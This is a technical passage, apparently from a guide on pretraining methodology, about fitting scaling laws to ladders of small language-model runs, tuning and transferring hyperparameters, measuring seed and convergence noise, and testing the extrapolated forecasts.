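| B | 1,500 | 929 |
| Reducible loss, 1 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Reducible loss, 1 billion parameters, 400 tokens per parameter | 0.414 | 0.506 |
| Best tokens per parameter | 44 | 3.5 |

Both laws would fit a ladder of small runs equally well if every run used 20 tokens per parameter. But they imply very different ways to allocate a compute budget, and their loss forecasts for an over-trained model differ by 0.09 nats, which is several times the gap between many candidate models.

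When α and β are close but not equal, the two terms have slightly different slopes, so a fit can in principle separate them, but the signal is weak. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the condition number for A and B, which measures how unevenly the data pin them down, grows as 1/(α − β)². Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents differ by about 0.06, but those in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit differ by only 0.018, which makes this factor 11 times larger.

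The ambiguity does no harm if the target run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the ladder. The developer can then fit the merged form, with one coefficient and one exponent, and compare candidates at that ratio. Fitting all five constants to such runs can produce large errors. In DataDecide, where every run has 100 tokens per parameter, the five-constant law had a relative error of 231% on the largest models, against 6.5% for a law in compute alone. The developer needs runs at several ratios to estimate the best split between parameters and tokens or to forecast a target run at a different ratio.

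Kricheli and colleagues compared two designs for small training runs by training about 1,900 models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five text datasets. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 token counts, giving ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and tested both on the same held-out runs. The crossed design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and its average error was 0.156, against 0.237 for the fixed ratios. The fixed-ratio laws had fitted their own training runs more closely, so a good fit to the small runs doesn't show that their ratios are varied enough.

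The proof is a stronger reason to avoid a single ratio than the 97.3% win rate, which overstates how general the result is. The 1,500 comparisons come from only 50 combinations of dataset, law and training epoch, each refitted from 30 random starts. The losing design also had 12 ratios, not the single ratio assumed in the proof, and they covered a much narrower range than the winner's. When the team gave both designs the same number of runs, the crossed design won 68.5% of comparisons for the Chinchilla law and was close to even on two of the five datasets. On ten public collections of runs from other groups, designs with more varied ratios won only half the time.

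Kricheli and colleagues also propose a test that a developer can apply before training, using only the planned ratios and a rough value for β. They applied it to 24 published designs, and 13 failed:

- Three of these designs, including DataDecide, used a single ratio.
- The OLMo ladder failed with ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200.
- The runs behind the MiniCPM models failed with ratios from 10 to 60. From these, the MiniCPM team had concluded that the best ratio was 192, far outside the range it had tried.

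Hoffmann's and Sardana's designs passed the test. Gadre's passed narrowly when each ratio counts equally, but it fails when each run counts equally. Failing the test does not make a ladder's forecasts wrong. The OLMo ladder forecast the task loss of two larger models with errors of 5.2% and 6.6%, even though both models were trained on far more tokens per parameter than any run in the fit.

For a developer who needs the full law, the paper recommends two widely separated ratios with the same model sizes at each. Its example has ten sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained at both 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. The runs at 400 take 95% of the compute. Runs at 4 and 80 would separate A from B equally well with a fifth of the compute, because the separation depends on the factor between the two ratios, as long as the law still holds for such short runs. It may not, since the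 short runs that Lourie and colleagues discarded had about 4 and 8 tokens per parameter before decay.

### How much tuning each size needs

*(Mis)Fitting* found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce, partly because several papers do not say how they fitted the curve. According to Lourie and colleagues' summary, it also found that laws from models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable, which is a reason to doubt very small ladders. Lourie and colleagues conclude that the main cause of this unreliability is poor tuning.

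They trained Llama-style models on educational web text and fitted the Chinchilla law to those with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. They used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to check decisions during the research and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each of the four smallest sizes, they tried more than 800 random configurations of seven hyperparameters, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They then examined what they would have found with fewer configurations. With 4 per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64, but its forecasts were poor and became accurate only with 256.

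A second set of fits used the full search and changed other parts of the method, starting from the best run at each size with no learning-rate decay. Choosing the best configuration separately for each token count halved the squared error on the test models. Decaying the learning rate cut the error by 98%. Forcing α and β to be equal made little difference. Porian and colleagues had found that decay hardly changes the estimate of the best model size, but it evidently matters a great deal for forecasting the loss.

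Poor tuning distorts the forecast so much because extrapolation magnifies errors at the ends of the ladder. If the irreducible loss were known, the fit would be a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the forecast would be a weighted sum of the measured points. For the four sizes and the 268-million-parameter test model used by Lourie and colleagues, their formula gives weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, from smallest to largest. If poor tuning leaves the reducible loss of the 4-million-parameter model 5% too high, the forecast is about 5.5% too low. Small models are the hardest to tune, so a ladder with little tuning will tend to give too steep a curve and make the large model look better than it will be.

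Good configurations become steadily easier to find as models get larger. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one configuration that close, a developer would need 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. Even this standard is loose, because 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token at four characters per token, more than ten times the gap between the hypothetical candidates A and B in the first section.

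Getting closer takes many more tries, and how many depends on γ, the effective number of hyperparameters. This is the number of independent directions in which a change of settings noticeably affects the loss near the optimum. With M random tries in that region, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as

M^(−2/γ)

Doubling the tries halves the distance when γ = 2 and cuts it by three quarters when γ = 1. Lourie and colleagues calculate that matching the precision of 100 tries at γ = 2 would take about 14 tries at γ = 1 and 858 at γ = 3. In their experiments, γ fell toward 1 as the models grew. The calculation ignores seed noise, which in practice limits how much more searching can help.

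These experiments answer only part of the survey's objection. They show that a scaling law exists below 100 million parameters and that thorough tuning reveals it, but the largest test model had only about 64 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. When the team fitted independent ladders, each with 128 runs at every size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away because their estimates of E varied widely. The ladder's ratios of tokens to parameters also varied by less than a factor of three, too little to pass Kricheli's test. This did not undermine the forecasts, because the test models had the same ratios. A developer who tunes lightly, or wants to forecast a run thousands of times larger, still has good reason to distrust a ladder of tiny models.

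Uneven tuning can also decide a comparison between candidates. Lourie and colleagues compared two architectures that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Post-norm, the older arrangement, was much more sensitive to its hyperparameters, and the team increased its search from 128 to over 500 configurations at the two smaller sizes. Giving both architectures the same brief search would have penalized post-norm for being hard to tune as well as for any other weakness. That penalty is fair if the developer will not be able to tune the full-scale model well either.

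### Carrying hyperparameters to larger models

No developer can try 256 configurations at full scale, so the settings for large runs have to come from small ones. But the best settings can change with model size. In a standard network, the best learning rate usually falls as the layers get wider. Each output then adds up changes to more weights, so a step of the same size has a larger effect.

One solution is to define the hyperparameters so that their best values don't change with model size. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with its width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at every width. With Adam optimizers, the most common family, the learning rate of the hidden layers is proportional to 1/width. A developer who finds that a base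 rate of 0.01 works best at width 256 can keep that setting at width 4,096, and μP divides the actual rate in the hidden layers by 16. Later versions extend μP to depth, batch size and training length.

Alternatively, the developer can let the best learning rate change with scale, find it at several small scales, and fit a power law to predict its value for the full run. If the best rate were 0.004 at 10^18 FLOPs and 0.003 at 10^19, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply it by 0.75, giving about 0.0013 at 10^22. DeepSeek and other groups have fitted laws of this kind. Bergsma and colleagues found in 2025 that the best weight decay and batch size also depend on tokens per parameter. A ladder with widely spread ratios therefore needs separate tuning at each ratio, or the effect of bad settings will be mistaken for an effect of the data.

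Results from Lourie and colleagues suggest why both approaches work reasonably well, although they did not compare the two. Large models tolerate a wider range of settings, so a configuration from a small model needs only slight adjustment. They also tried to model how the loss depends on hyperparameters across sizes. Assuming that the best settings are the same at every size roughly halved the squared error at 268 million parameters, compared with ignoring hyperparameters. Allowing the best settings to change with size reduced the error further, but no version worked consistently.

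A transfer rule that works for the baseline may still fail for a candidate with a new optimizer or architecture. In the post-norm models, sensitivity fell only slightly with size, and many configurations still clustered around a poor loss at 134 million parameters. For each candidate that changes the optimizer or architecture, the developer should run a check that takes little compute: search thoroughly at two sizes, then see whether applying the rule to the best settings at the smaller size comes close to the best loss at the larger one.

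### A worked budget

Tiny models can be tuned thoroughly because each training run takes very little compute. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues point out that one run with 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

Suppose a developer wants to choose among five recipes for a model of about 17 billion parameters. That is 16 times the size of a 1-billion-parameter model, so at the same ratio of tokens to parameters the target run costs as much as 256 runs at 1 billion. One possible ladder for each candidate is:

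| Parameters | Configurations | Cost of one run, in 1B runs | Total cost, in 1B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 256 | 1/65,536 | 0.004 |
| 34 million | 256 | 1/1,024 | 0.25 |
| 134 million | 64 | 1/64 | 1.00 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| All sizes | 578 | | 3.25 |

The five ladders together use about as much compute as 16 runs at 1 billion parameters, or 6.4% of the target run's compute. If the developer branches off decayed results at all eight token counts, rather than only at the end of each run, the compute rises by 70%, to about 11% of the target run's.

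The number of configurations falls as models get larger because larger models need a smaller search. At 4 million parameters, Lourie and colleagues treated only the best 8% or so of full-length runs as close enough to the optimum for their formula to apply, so 256 configurations would yield about 20 useful runs. At 134 million parameters the share was about half, so 64 configurations would yield about 32. At 1 billion, the developer does two runs, one with the transferred settings and one with a somewhat different learning rate as a check.

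The two largest runs take 61% of the budget, but they reduce the extrapolation factor from more than 16,000 to 256, close to the 300 in Marin's Delphi forecast. Without them, by the straight-line formula, a 1% error in the reducible loss of the largest model in the fit would change the forecast by 2.1%, compared with 1.2% when the ladder includes the 1-billion-parameter runs. The weight on the smallest model would also grow in magnitude, from −0.7 to −1.6. Lourie and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that the smallest models should get the most runs and the largest should get the most compute, but they have not yet tested that allocation in practice.

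This ladder has only four sizes, one fewer than Choshen and colleagues recommend. Adding a fifth at 17 million parameters, with 256 configurations, would use only 0.06 times the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run per candidate. It would help reveal a bad point among the small models but do little to stabilize the far end of the curve.

If the developer plans to over-train the target, the ladder also needs runs at a second, higher ratio of tokens to parameters. Assuming the runs in the table use 20 tokens per parameter, training the same model at 400 takes 20 times as much compute. For each candidate, adding 64 configurations at 4 million parameters, 32 at 34 million and 4 at 134 million at the higher ratio would take as much compute as 1.9 runs of the 1-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Training the 1-billion-parameter model once at the higher ratio would take as much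 as 20 such runs, which is more than all five original ladders combined.

Working in two stages takes less compute. The first stage trains all five candidates at the three smaller sizes, which takes as much compute as 6.3 runs at 1 billion parameters. The second trains only the best two candidates at the two largest sizes, bringing the total to 10.3 runs instead of 16.3. The first stage may eliminate a recipe whose advantage appears only at larger sizes. If the third candidate is close to the second, training it at the two largest sizes as well adds less than 1% of the target run's compute.

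## Measuring noise from random seeds and unfinished training

Suppose a developer ranks five candidates after a first stage of small runs. Dropping the third makes sense only if the gap between it and the second is larger than the typical difference between two runs of the same recipe. Seed noise is the variation between runs that differ only in random initialization or data order. Convergence noise comes from unfinished training, when the learning rate has not decayed or the loss depends on which checkpoint the developer reads. Repeating runs reduces seed noise but does little about an undecayed learning rate, so the developer needs to know which kind of noise affects a comparison.

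### Where the differences come from

Training starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, determines each of these. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia models to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The training software shuffled whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so changing the data seed changed the sequences themselves as well as their order.

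Hardware can also add randomness. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can change slightly when parallel processors add the same numbers in a different order, and training amplifies the difference. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by using hardware that repeats every calculation bit for bit. They also cite earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation in final loss, so on ordinary hardware, two runs with the same seeds may end almost as far apart as two runs with different seeds.

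Differences in initialization, data order and rounding make some repeats of a training run score higher and others lower. If a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n repeats has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so averaging four repeats halves the noise.

The loss also varies from one checkpoint to the next within a run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates this variation from seed noise by averaging each run's last few checkpoints before comparing seeds. Because repeating large runs takes so much compute, it also proposes a substitute that needs only one run, the standard deviation across that run's final checkpoints. This can underestimate seed noise because the checkpoints share one initialization and one data order, so an unlucky seed shifts them all together.

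Stopping training before the learning rate has decayed usually raises the loss of every repeat, so averaging ten repeats would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Software faults have the same effect. Choshen and colleagues report that Pythia 6.9B has two versions because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and that the versions' losses differ by 40%, about ten times the largest seed effect they mention.

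The held-out text is another source of error that repeating runs doesn't remove. If the sample is hard, every run's loss goes up. This error mostly cancels in a comparison if all candidates are evaluated on the same text, which is why Kim and colleagues used one set of 4 million tokens for all their experiments.

### How large seed noise is

Kim and colleagues measured seed noise in a model with 300 million parameters that made 16 passes over 200 million tokens. They trained five models with different seeds for both initialization and data order, five with only the initialization varying and five with only the data order varying. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 nats, respectively. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105, so either source alone seems to produce most of the noise. But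 five runs give only a rough estimate. Assuming normally distributed losses, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, which includes the other two.

Other groups have measured very different amounts of noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately drawn pools of text. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, repeated one recipe three times on each of two NVIDIA models. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) used very short runs on a Mac mini. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) studied translation models and drew five new training sets at each of three small sizes. *SPICE* (2026) reports one seed per configuration because its developers preferred to use their compute for tuning, but it quotes a four-seed measurement from related work.

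| Source | Setting | What varied | Spread in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion unique tokens | Sampled text | SD 0.0002 to 0.0032 nats (0.007% to 0.10%) |
| *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-H 8B, 1 trillion tokens | Repeats of one recipe | Largest difference 0.04% and 0.064% |
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million parameters, 200 million unique tokens | Initialization and data order | SD 0.0082 nats (0.23%) |
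| Related work quoted in *SPICE* | 134 million parameters | Four seeds | SD at most 0.011 |
| *Who Moved the Frontier?* | Five-minute runs | Initialization only | SD 0.038 bits per byte |
| Bansal and colleagues | 250,000 to 1 million sentence pairs | Sampled text and seeds | SD up to 2% |
| Choshen and colleagues | Published restarts of one architecture | Initialization | Up to 3.5% or 4% |

The estimates disagree partly because they use different statistics. The figure from Choshen and colleagues is the top of the range they found in published work, so it is a poor guide to the difference between a typical pair of runs. The NVFP4 figures are each the largest difference among three runs, which averages 1.7 times the standard deviation, so they correspond to standard deviations of only about 0.02% and 0.04%.

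The amount of training matters more. At four bytes per token, the five-minute runs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 nats per token, over ten times Kim's figure, even though only the initialization varied. Bansal and colleagues chose small training sets because repeating those runs took little compute, and they expected less variation with larger sets. They estimated that noise of 2% would give a fitted exponent a standard deviation of 0.02, when the exponents were near 0.28.

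Training settings can change the noise at a fixed model size. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the standard deviation was 15 times larger at a batch size of 256 than at 32. The cause is unclear because the learning rate and the number of passes also differed, and each standard deviation was calculated from three runs. The best batch size was 64 in all three pools, so the noise did not affect that choice.

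Larger models may also be more consistent across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size, token by token. The seeds' predictions grew apart early in training, when the models began to use context. Later, the predictions slowly became more alike again for the larger models, but never did for the smallest. The average loss fell steadily throughout, so runs' predictions can differ a good deal on individual tokens even when their losses are similar.

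Because these figures vary so much, a developer cannot safely use a σ from another group's paper. The developer has to estimate it from repeated runs in their own setup, preferably at each of the smaller sizes.

### How a high learning rate hides progress

Each training step moves the parameters in a direction estimated from one batch of text, and the estimate is partly noise. With a high learning rate, the parameters overshoot and bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss surface while drifting slowly along its floor. The measured loss is the height of the floor plus the height added by bouncing. As the learning rate falls, the steps get shorter and the parameters bounce less, so the loss drops toward the floor that the run had already reached.

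A model with one parameter, x, shows what controls the extra height. Suppose the loss near the bottom of the valley is hx²/2, where h is the steepness of the walls. Each step changes x by −η(hx + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is random noise with variance s². The variance of x, V, settles where the pull toward the bottom balances the new noise:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

When ηh is small, V is about ηs²/(2h), and the average extra loss is

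hV/2 ≈ ηs²/4

Halving the learning rate therefore halves the extra loss. So does doubling the batch size, because averaging over twice as much text halves s².

Real networks show the same pattern. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models at a constant learning rate and then decayed it over the last 20% of the tokens. Decay generally lowered the loss more when the learning rate was high or the batches were small. The gain also depended on model size and token count.

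The results from Ajroldi and colleagues are evidence against skipping runs with decay and subtracting a standard correction instead. Runs with decay took about 79% of the study's compute. Earlier work by Rütte and colleagues had suggested that such a correction might work, because it found that decay shifts the loss by a constant factor.

Suppose candidate P trains at a higher learning rate than candidate Q. Before the learning rate decays, P's loss is 2.34 nats, of which 0.08 comes from the weights oscillating. Q's loss is 2.32 nats, of which 0.03 comes from oscillation. Q appears better, but decay removes the oscillation and leaves P ahead, at 2.26 nats against 2.29. Repeating the undecayed runs would make the developer more confident in Q, the worse candidate.

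Kim and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind with weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training. They compared their best runs at the usual setting of 0.1 and at a tuned setting of 1.6. The loss of the run at 1.6 fell much more slowly at first, then dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower. The two runs also differed in learning rate and number of passes, but the same thing happened when the team raised only weight decay. They concluded that developers should compare such runs only at the end of training.

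The same mechanism explains why a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from a completed short run. If we ignore warmup, a 40-billion-token run whose learning rate follows a cosine curve down to zero is still at half its peak rate after 20 billion tokens. A run planned for 20 billion tokens has reached zero by then, so its bouncing has died down.

The two models also differ in their learning rates up to that point, which have averaged 82% of the peak in the longer run and 50% in the shorter one. The longer run may therefore have moved farther along the valley. Choshen and colleagues, who fit their laws to intermediate checkpoints, note that current theory does not predict how partly trained and completed models differ.

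When candidates are close, it is safer to rank them after copying each checkpoint and decaying the learning rate from there, as in the branching scheme described in the previous section. The decay should take up the same share of every candidate's run and end at a learning rate close to zero.

### Loss spikes and outlier runs

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. An early spike may not affect the final loss if the run recovers fully, but a loss measured during the recovery is too high. Some runs never fully recover. Choshen and colleagues found that spikes are more likely in the earliest part of training, which is another reason to leave that part out of a fit.

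PolyPythias gives an idea of how often a training run goes wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues searched its fifty runs for any whose final benchmark scores were more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. They found two, both of models with 410 million parameters. Those two were also the only runs with loss spikes.

They then described each checkpoint by statistics of its parameters, such as their average magnitude and variance, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Both bad runs departed from the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. So far the states are not a useful early warning, because predicting a run's final performance from them required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

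Only two of the fifty runs (4%) were bad, but both were among the ten at the largest size, a rate of 20%. If that is the true rate at that size, a developer who trained five candidates once each would have a 67% chance of at least one bad run. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, and other recipes may be more or less stable. The risk is high enough to justify rerunning any candidate whose run had a spike, using a new seed. If the second run also has a spike, the recipe is probably unstable, which should count against it.

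### How many repeats a comparison needs

Suppose one candidate's true loss is lower than the other's by g, and the developer trains n seeds of each. Each candidate's average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The developer ranks the pair correctly when this difference has the right sign. The probability of that is

Φ(g / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 0.008 and g = 0.01, one seed gives Φ(0.88), or 81%, and four seeds give Φ(1.77), or 96%.

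| True gap (nats) | 1 seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each | 8 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67% | 73% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.010 | 81% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.020 | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds the developer needs for the same confidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, where runs are noisier. It sets a stricter standard by requiring an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level. Meeting that standard takes about 15.7(σ/g)² seeds per candidate, or about 10 in the example above. For a gain of 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5, it takes 99.

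A developer who has to pick one of two new recipes can accept weaker evidence. The stricter standard suits a change that would replace a trusted baseline, because useless changes can easily look good on one seed. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study that ran the unchanged code of a training-speed benchmark 693 times. The study estimated that a one-seed check requiring a gain of at least 64 training steps would accept about one useless change in seven.

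More candidates make the choice harder. If one of five models has a true loss 0.01 nats lower than the other four, which are equally good, it will have the lowest measured loss only 57% of the time with one seed per model and 89% of the time with four.

These figures assume that the errors are normal and independent, average to zero, and have the same known σ for every candidate. Outlier runs and unfinished training violate these assumptions. Even without such problems, σ is seldom known well. Across the interval around Kim's five-run estimate of σ, the one-seed probability for a gap of 0.01 could range from 62% to 92%. If the candidates seem about equally noisy, the developer can pool their repeats to narrow the interval. With three seeds for each of five candidates, its upper end would be about 1.8 times the estimate, compared with 2.9 times for five runs of one candidate.

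#### What shared randomness saves

Candidates that train on the same dataset can also share a data order. Any effect of the order that is common to both then cancels in the comparison. If ρ is the correlation between the two candidates' losses, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages becomes

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

Kim's measurements suggest that sharing the data order between candidates helps only a little. Fixing the order reduced the variance by 14%, from 0.0082² to 0.0076². If the order affected both candidates identically, ρ would be 0.14, and the chance of ranking them correctly with one seed would rise from 81% to 83%. Using 16% more seeds would help about as much. Developers should share the order because it takes no extra compute, but they still need to repeat runs with different seeds.

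Candidates that differ in one small respect may share more noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short extra training phase on 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. The baseline's average benchmark score varied by 0.5 points between seeds, but the gain over the baseline varied by only 0.2. If the noise were independent, the gain would normally have varied more than the baseline score. Three seeds are too few to rely on, and these are benchmark scores, so a developer would need to measure whether the noise also partly cancels when comparing losses.

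#### Luck in the tuning

Repeats also matter after hyperparameter tuning, because the lowest loss in a search is partly due to luck. If 20 configurations are equally good and σ is 0.008, the lowest measured loss will on average be 0.015 nats below their true loss, compared with 0.009 for five configurations. A candidate that gets the longer search therefore gains a false advantage of nearly 0.006 nats, even if the extra tuning achieved nothing. Rerunning each candidate's best configuration with fresh seeds, and comparing only the new runs, removes this bias.

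Ajroldi and colleagues reduce the effect of noise in another way. For each model size and token count, they fit a smooth quadratic surface to the losses from at least 15 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and take its lowest point as the best setting. They tested their scaling law for batch size on a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. Its predictions differed by 22% on average from the batch size with the lowest raw loss, but by only 10% from the batch size at the surface's lowest point.

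### Warning signs

Once the developer has estimated σ, they can check each run against the fitted curve. If σ = 0.008, ordinary seed noise is too small to explain a run that is 0.03 nats off the curve. The cause could be poor tuning at that size, a loss spike, a software fault or the wrong formula. Small residuals are less informative, because fitting pulls the curve toward the errors in the data. When the developer fits a curve with three constants to five runs, the typical residual is only about 63% of σ.

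A ranking is also doubtful if it flips between late checkpoints. The developer can check by plotting the difference between two candidates over roughly the last ten checkpoints. If the sign keeps changing after the learning rate has nearly reached zero, the gap is smaller than the variation between checkpoints, and the developer should treat the candidates as tied or train more seeds. A single reversal while the learning rate is decaying is more likely to be real progress becoming visible, so the later ranking is more reliable. Even if one candidate leads throughout, its lead may still be due to a lucky seed.

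One outlier can distort the whole fit, so the developer can also refit the curve with each run left out in turn and see how far the forecast moves. A large shift does not show that the omitted run is abnormal, because leaving out a sound run at the end of the ladder also moves the forecast a great deal.

The most direct way to check a suspect run is to repeat it with a new seed. In the previous section's worked budget, repeating a 134-million-parameter run would add 0.5% to a candidate's compute, while repeating a 1-billion-parameter run would add 31%. With σ = 0.008, the difference between two sound runs has a standard deviation of 0.011 nats. If the original and the repeat differ by more than about 0.023 nats, one of them is probably an outlier, and a third run will usually show which.

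## Fitting the curve and testing its forecast

Once the small runs are finished and the developer knows roughly how noisy they are, they fit a curve to each ladder and extrapolate it to the target run's compute. Fitting uses almost no compute, but the developer's choices at this step can change the forecast by more than the gap between two candidates.

### The objective and the search

To fit a law, the developer needs an objective, a number that measures how far the curve is from the measured losses, and then looks for the constants that make it smallest. The simplest objective is the sum of squared differences. Most scaling-law studies instead follow Hoffmann and colleagues, who compared the logarithms of the losses. For each run, the residual is

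r = log(forecast loss) − log(measured loss)

which for small errors is almost the same as the relative error. They then applied the Huber error, which grows with the square of a small residual but only in proportion to a large one:

H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001

Under squared error, a run 1% off the curve counts 100 times as much as a run 0.1% off. Under this Huber error it counts 19 times as much, so one bad run pulls the curve less. The threshold is so low that, with the seed noise of 0.23% that Kim and colleagues measured, about two thirds of ordinary runs would lie beyond it. The Huber error also gives little protection in a short ladder, because the curve can bend toward a bad run that has no close neighbors. Mlodozeniec and Frei report, from informal experience, that fits to log losses extrapolate better than fits to raw losses.

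The objective usually has several local minima, and an ordinary optimizer finds only one of them, depending on where it starts. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran an optimizer called L-BFGS from each point on a grid of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and kept the best result.

Even a large grid can miss the best fit. To find out by how much, Mlodozeniec and Frei used a branch-and-bound search, which divides the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrote the law so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss of every run. Two opposite corners of a box then give the lowest and highest loss that the law can predict for each run with constants from that box. If even the most favorable values in that range fit worse than the best fit so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half. It stops when no remaining box could improve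 the fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

On four published ladders, the usual fitting procedure with 3,125 starting points ended with an objective value 2% to 180% above the true minimum. More starting points generally helped, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. A developer using this procedure should run it from at least two different grids of starting points and compare both the forecasts and the objective values.

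Some laws are simpler to fit when the objective is squared error on the raw loss. For any fixed exponents, linear regression gives the remaining constants, so the developer has to search over only two exponents for the Chinchilla law and one for a law in compute alone. Czech and colleagues use this shortcut.

### How one noisy run moves the forecast

Suppose a recipe's true losses follow

L = 1.90 + 1.60x^(−0.14)

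where x is compute in units of 10^18 FLOPs. The developer trains small runs at x = 1, 10 and 100 and wants to forecast the loss at x = 100,000, an extrapolation factor of 1,000. Without noise, the three losses are 3.500, 3.059 and 2.740, and the target's loss is 2.219.

Three runs are just enough to solve for the three constants. Since each run has ten times the compute of the one before, the reducible loss shrinks by the same factor q each time. Call the losses L1, L2 and L3. Then

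q = (L2 − L3)/(L1 − L2)

a = (L1 − L2)/(1 − q)

E = L1 − a

The target is five tenfold steps above the first run, so its forecast loss is E + aq^5.

Suppose seed noise raises the third loss by 0.01, to 2.750. The second gain is then slightly smaller, so q falls from 0.724 to 0.702 and the fitted curve flattens sooner than the true one. The estimate of E rises from 1.90 to 2.02 and the forecast rises from 2.219 to 2.273, so an error of 0.01 in one small run shifts the forecast by 0.054.

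If the developer knew that E was 1.90, they could subtract it from each loss, take logarithms and fit a straight line by least squares. The same error in the third run would then move the forecast by only 0.009. The next table repeats the calculation with the error in each of the other runs.

| Run raised by 0.01 | Estimated E | Forecast with E fitted | Forecast with E known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.900 | 2.219 | 2.219 |
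| x = 1 | 1.964 | 2.240 | 2.216 |
| x = 10 | 1.671 | 2.148 | 2.220 |
| x = 100 | 2.022 | 2.273 | 2.228 |

With E fitted, all four curves pass exactly through their three runs, but their forecasts differ by up to 0.125 nats, six times the gap between the hypothetical candidates A and B in the first section. A good fit to the small runs is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

At x = 100 the reducible loss is still 0.84 nats, so E can be estimated only from how much smaller the second gain is than the first. An error in the middle run raises one gain and lowers the other, so it has a larger effect than an error in either of the other runs when E is fitted, but almost no effect when E is known.

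If all three runs have independent seed noise of 0.008 nats, the forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.07 nats when E is fitted and 0.008 when E is known. With E fitted, training four seeds at every scale would halve the standard deviation to 0.036. Repeating only the middle run takes less compute. Nine extra runs at x = 10 take slightly less compute than one extra run at x = 100, but they reduce the standard deviation more, to 0.050 instead of 0.064.

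The developer can also fix E at a value from elsewhere. This removes most of the noise but biases the forecast if the value is wrong. In the example, fixing E at 1.80 would make the forecast about 0.03 nats too low even with noiseless runs.

Real ladders have the same weakness, as estimates of E varied widely between the independent ladders described earlier. Lourie and colleagues, who fitted those ladders, conclude that a developer who extrapolates far enough ends up comparing the candidates' estimates of E, which are unreliable until the losses begin to level off.

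### Different laws that fit equally well

Another problem besides noise is that quite different constants can fit the same measurements almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and Mlodozeniec and Frei studied how much it affects scaling laws.

They first generated ten artificial runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, with 2% noise, and fitted a power law plus a constant. Two of the fits had objectives within 0.12% of each other. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, 300 times the compute of the largest run, these two curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they implied for the same loss. The team then used branch and bound to find the full range of forecasts from fits within 1% of the best objective. At that scale, they ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

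The true loss at 3 × 10^23 FLOPs was below that range, at about 0.045, less than half the lowest forecast. This value comes from the formula Mlodozeniec and Frei used to generate the data, which has no constant term and whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along the ladder. The fitted law wrongly represented the change of slope as the approach to a floor. A range of near-equal fits shows how poorly the data determine the constants of one formula, but it does not account for the chance that the formula is wrong.

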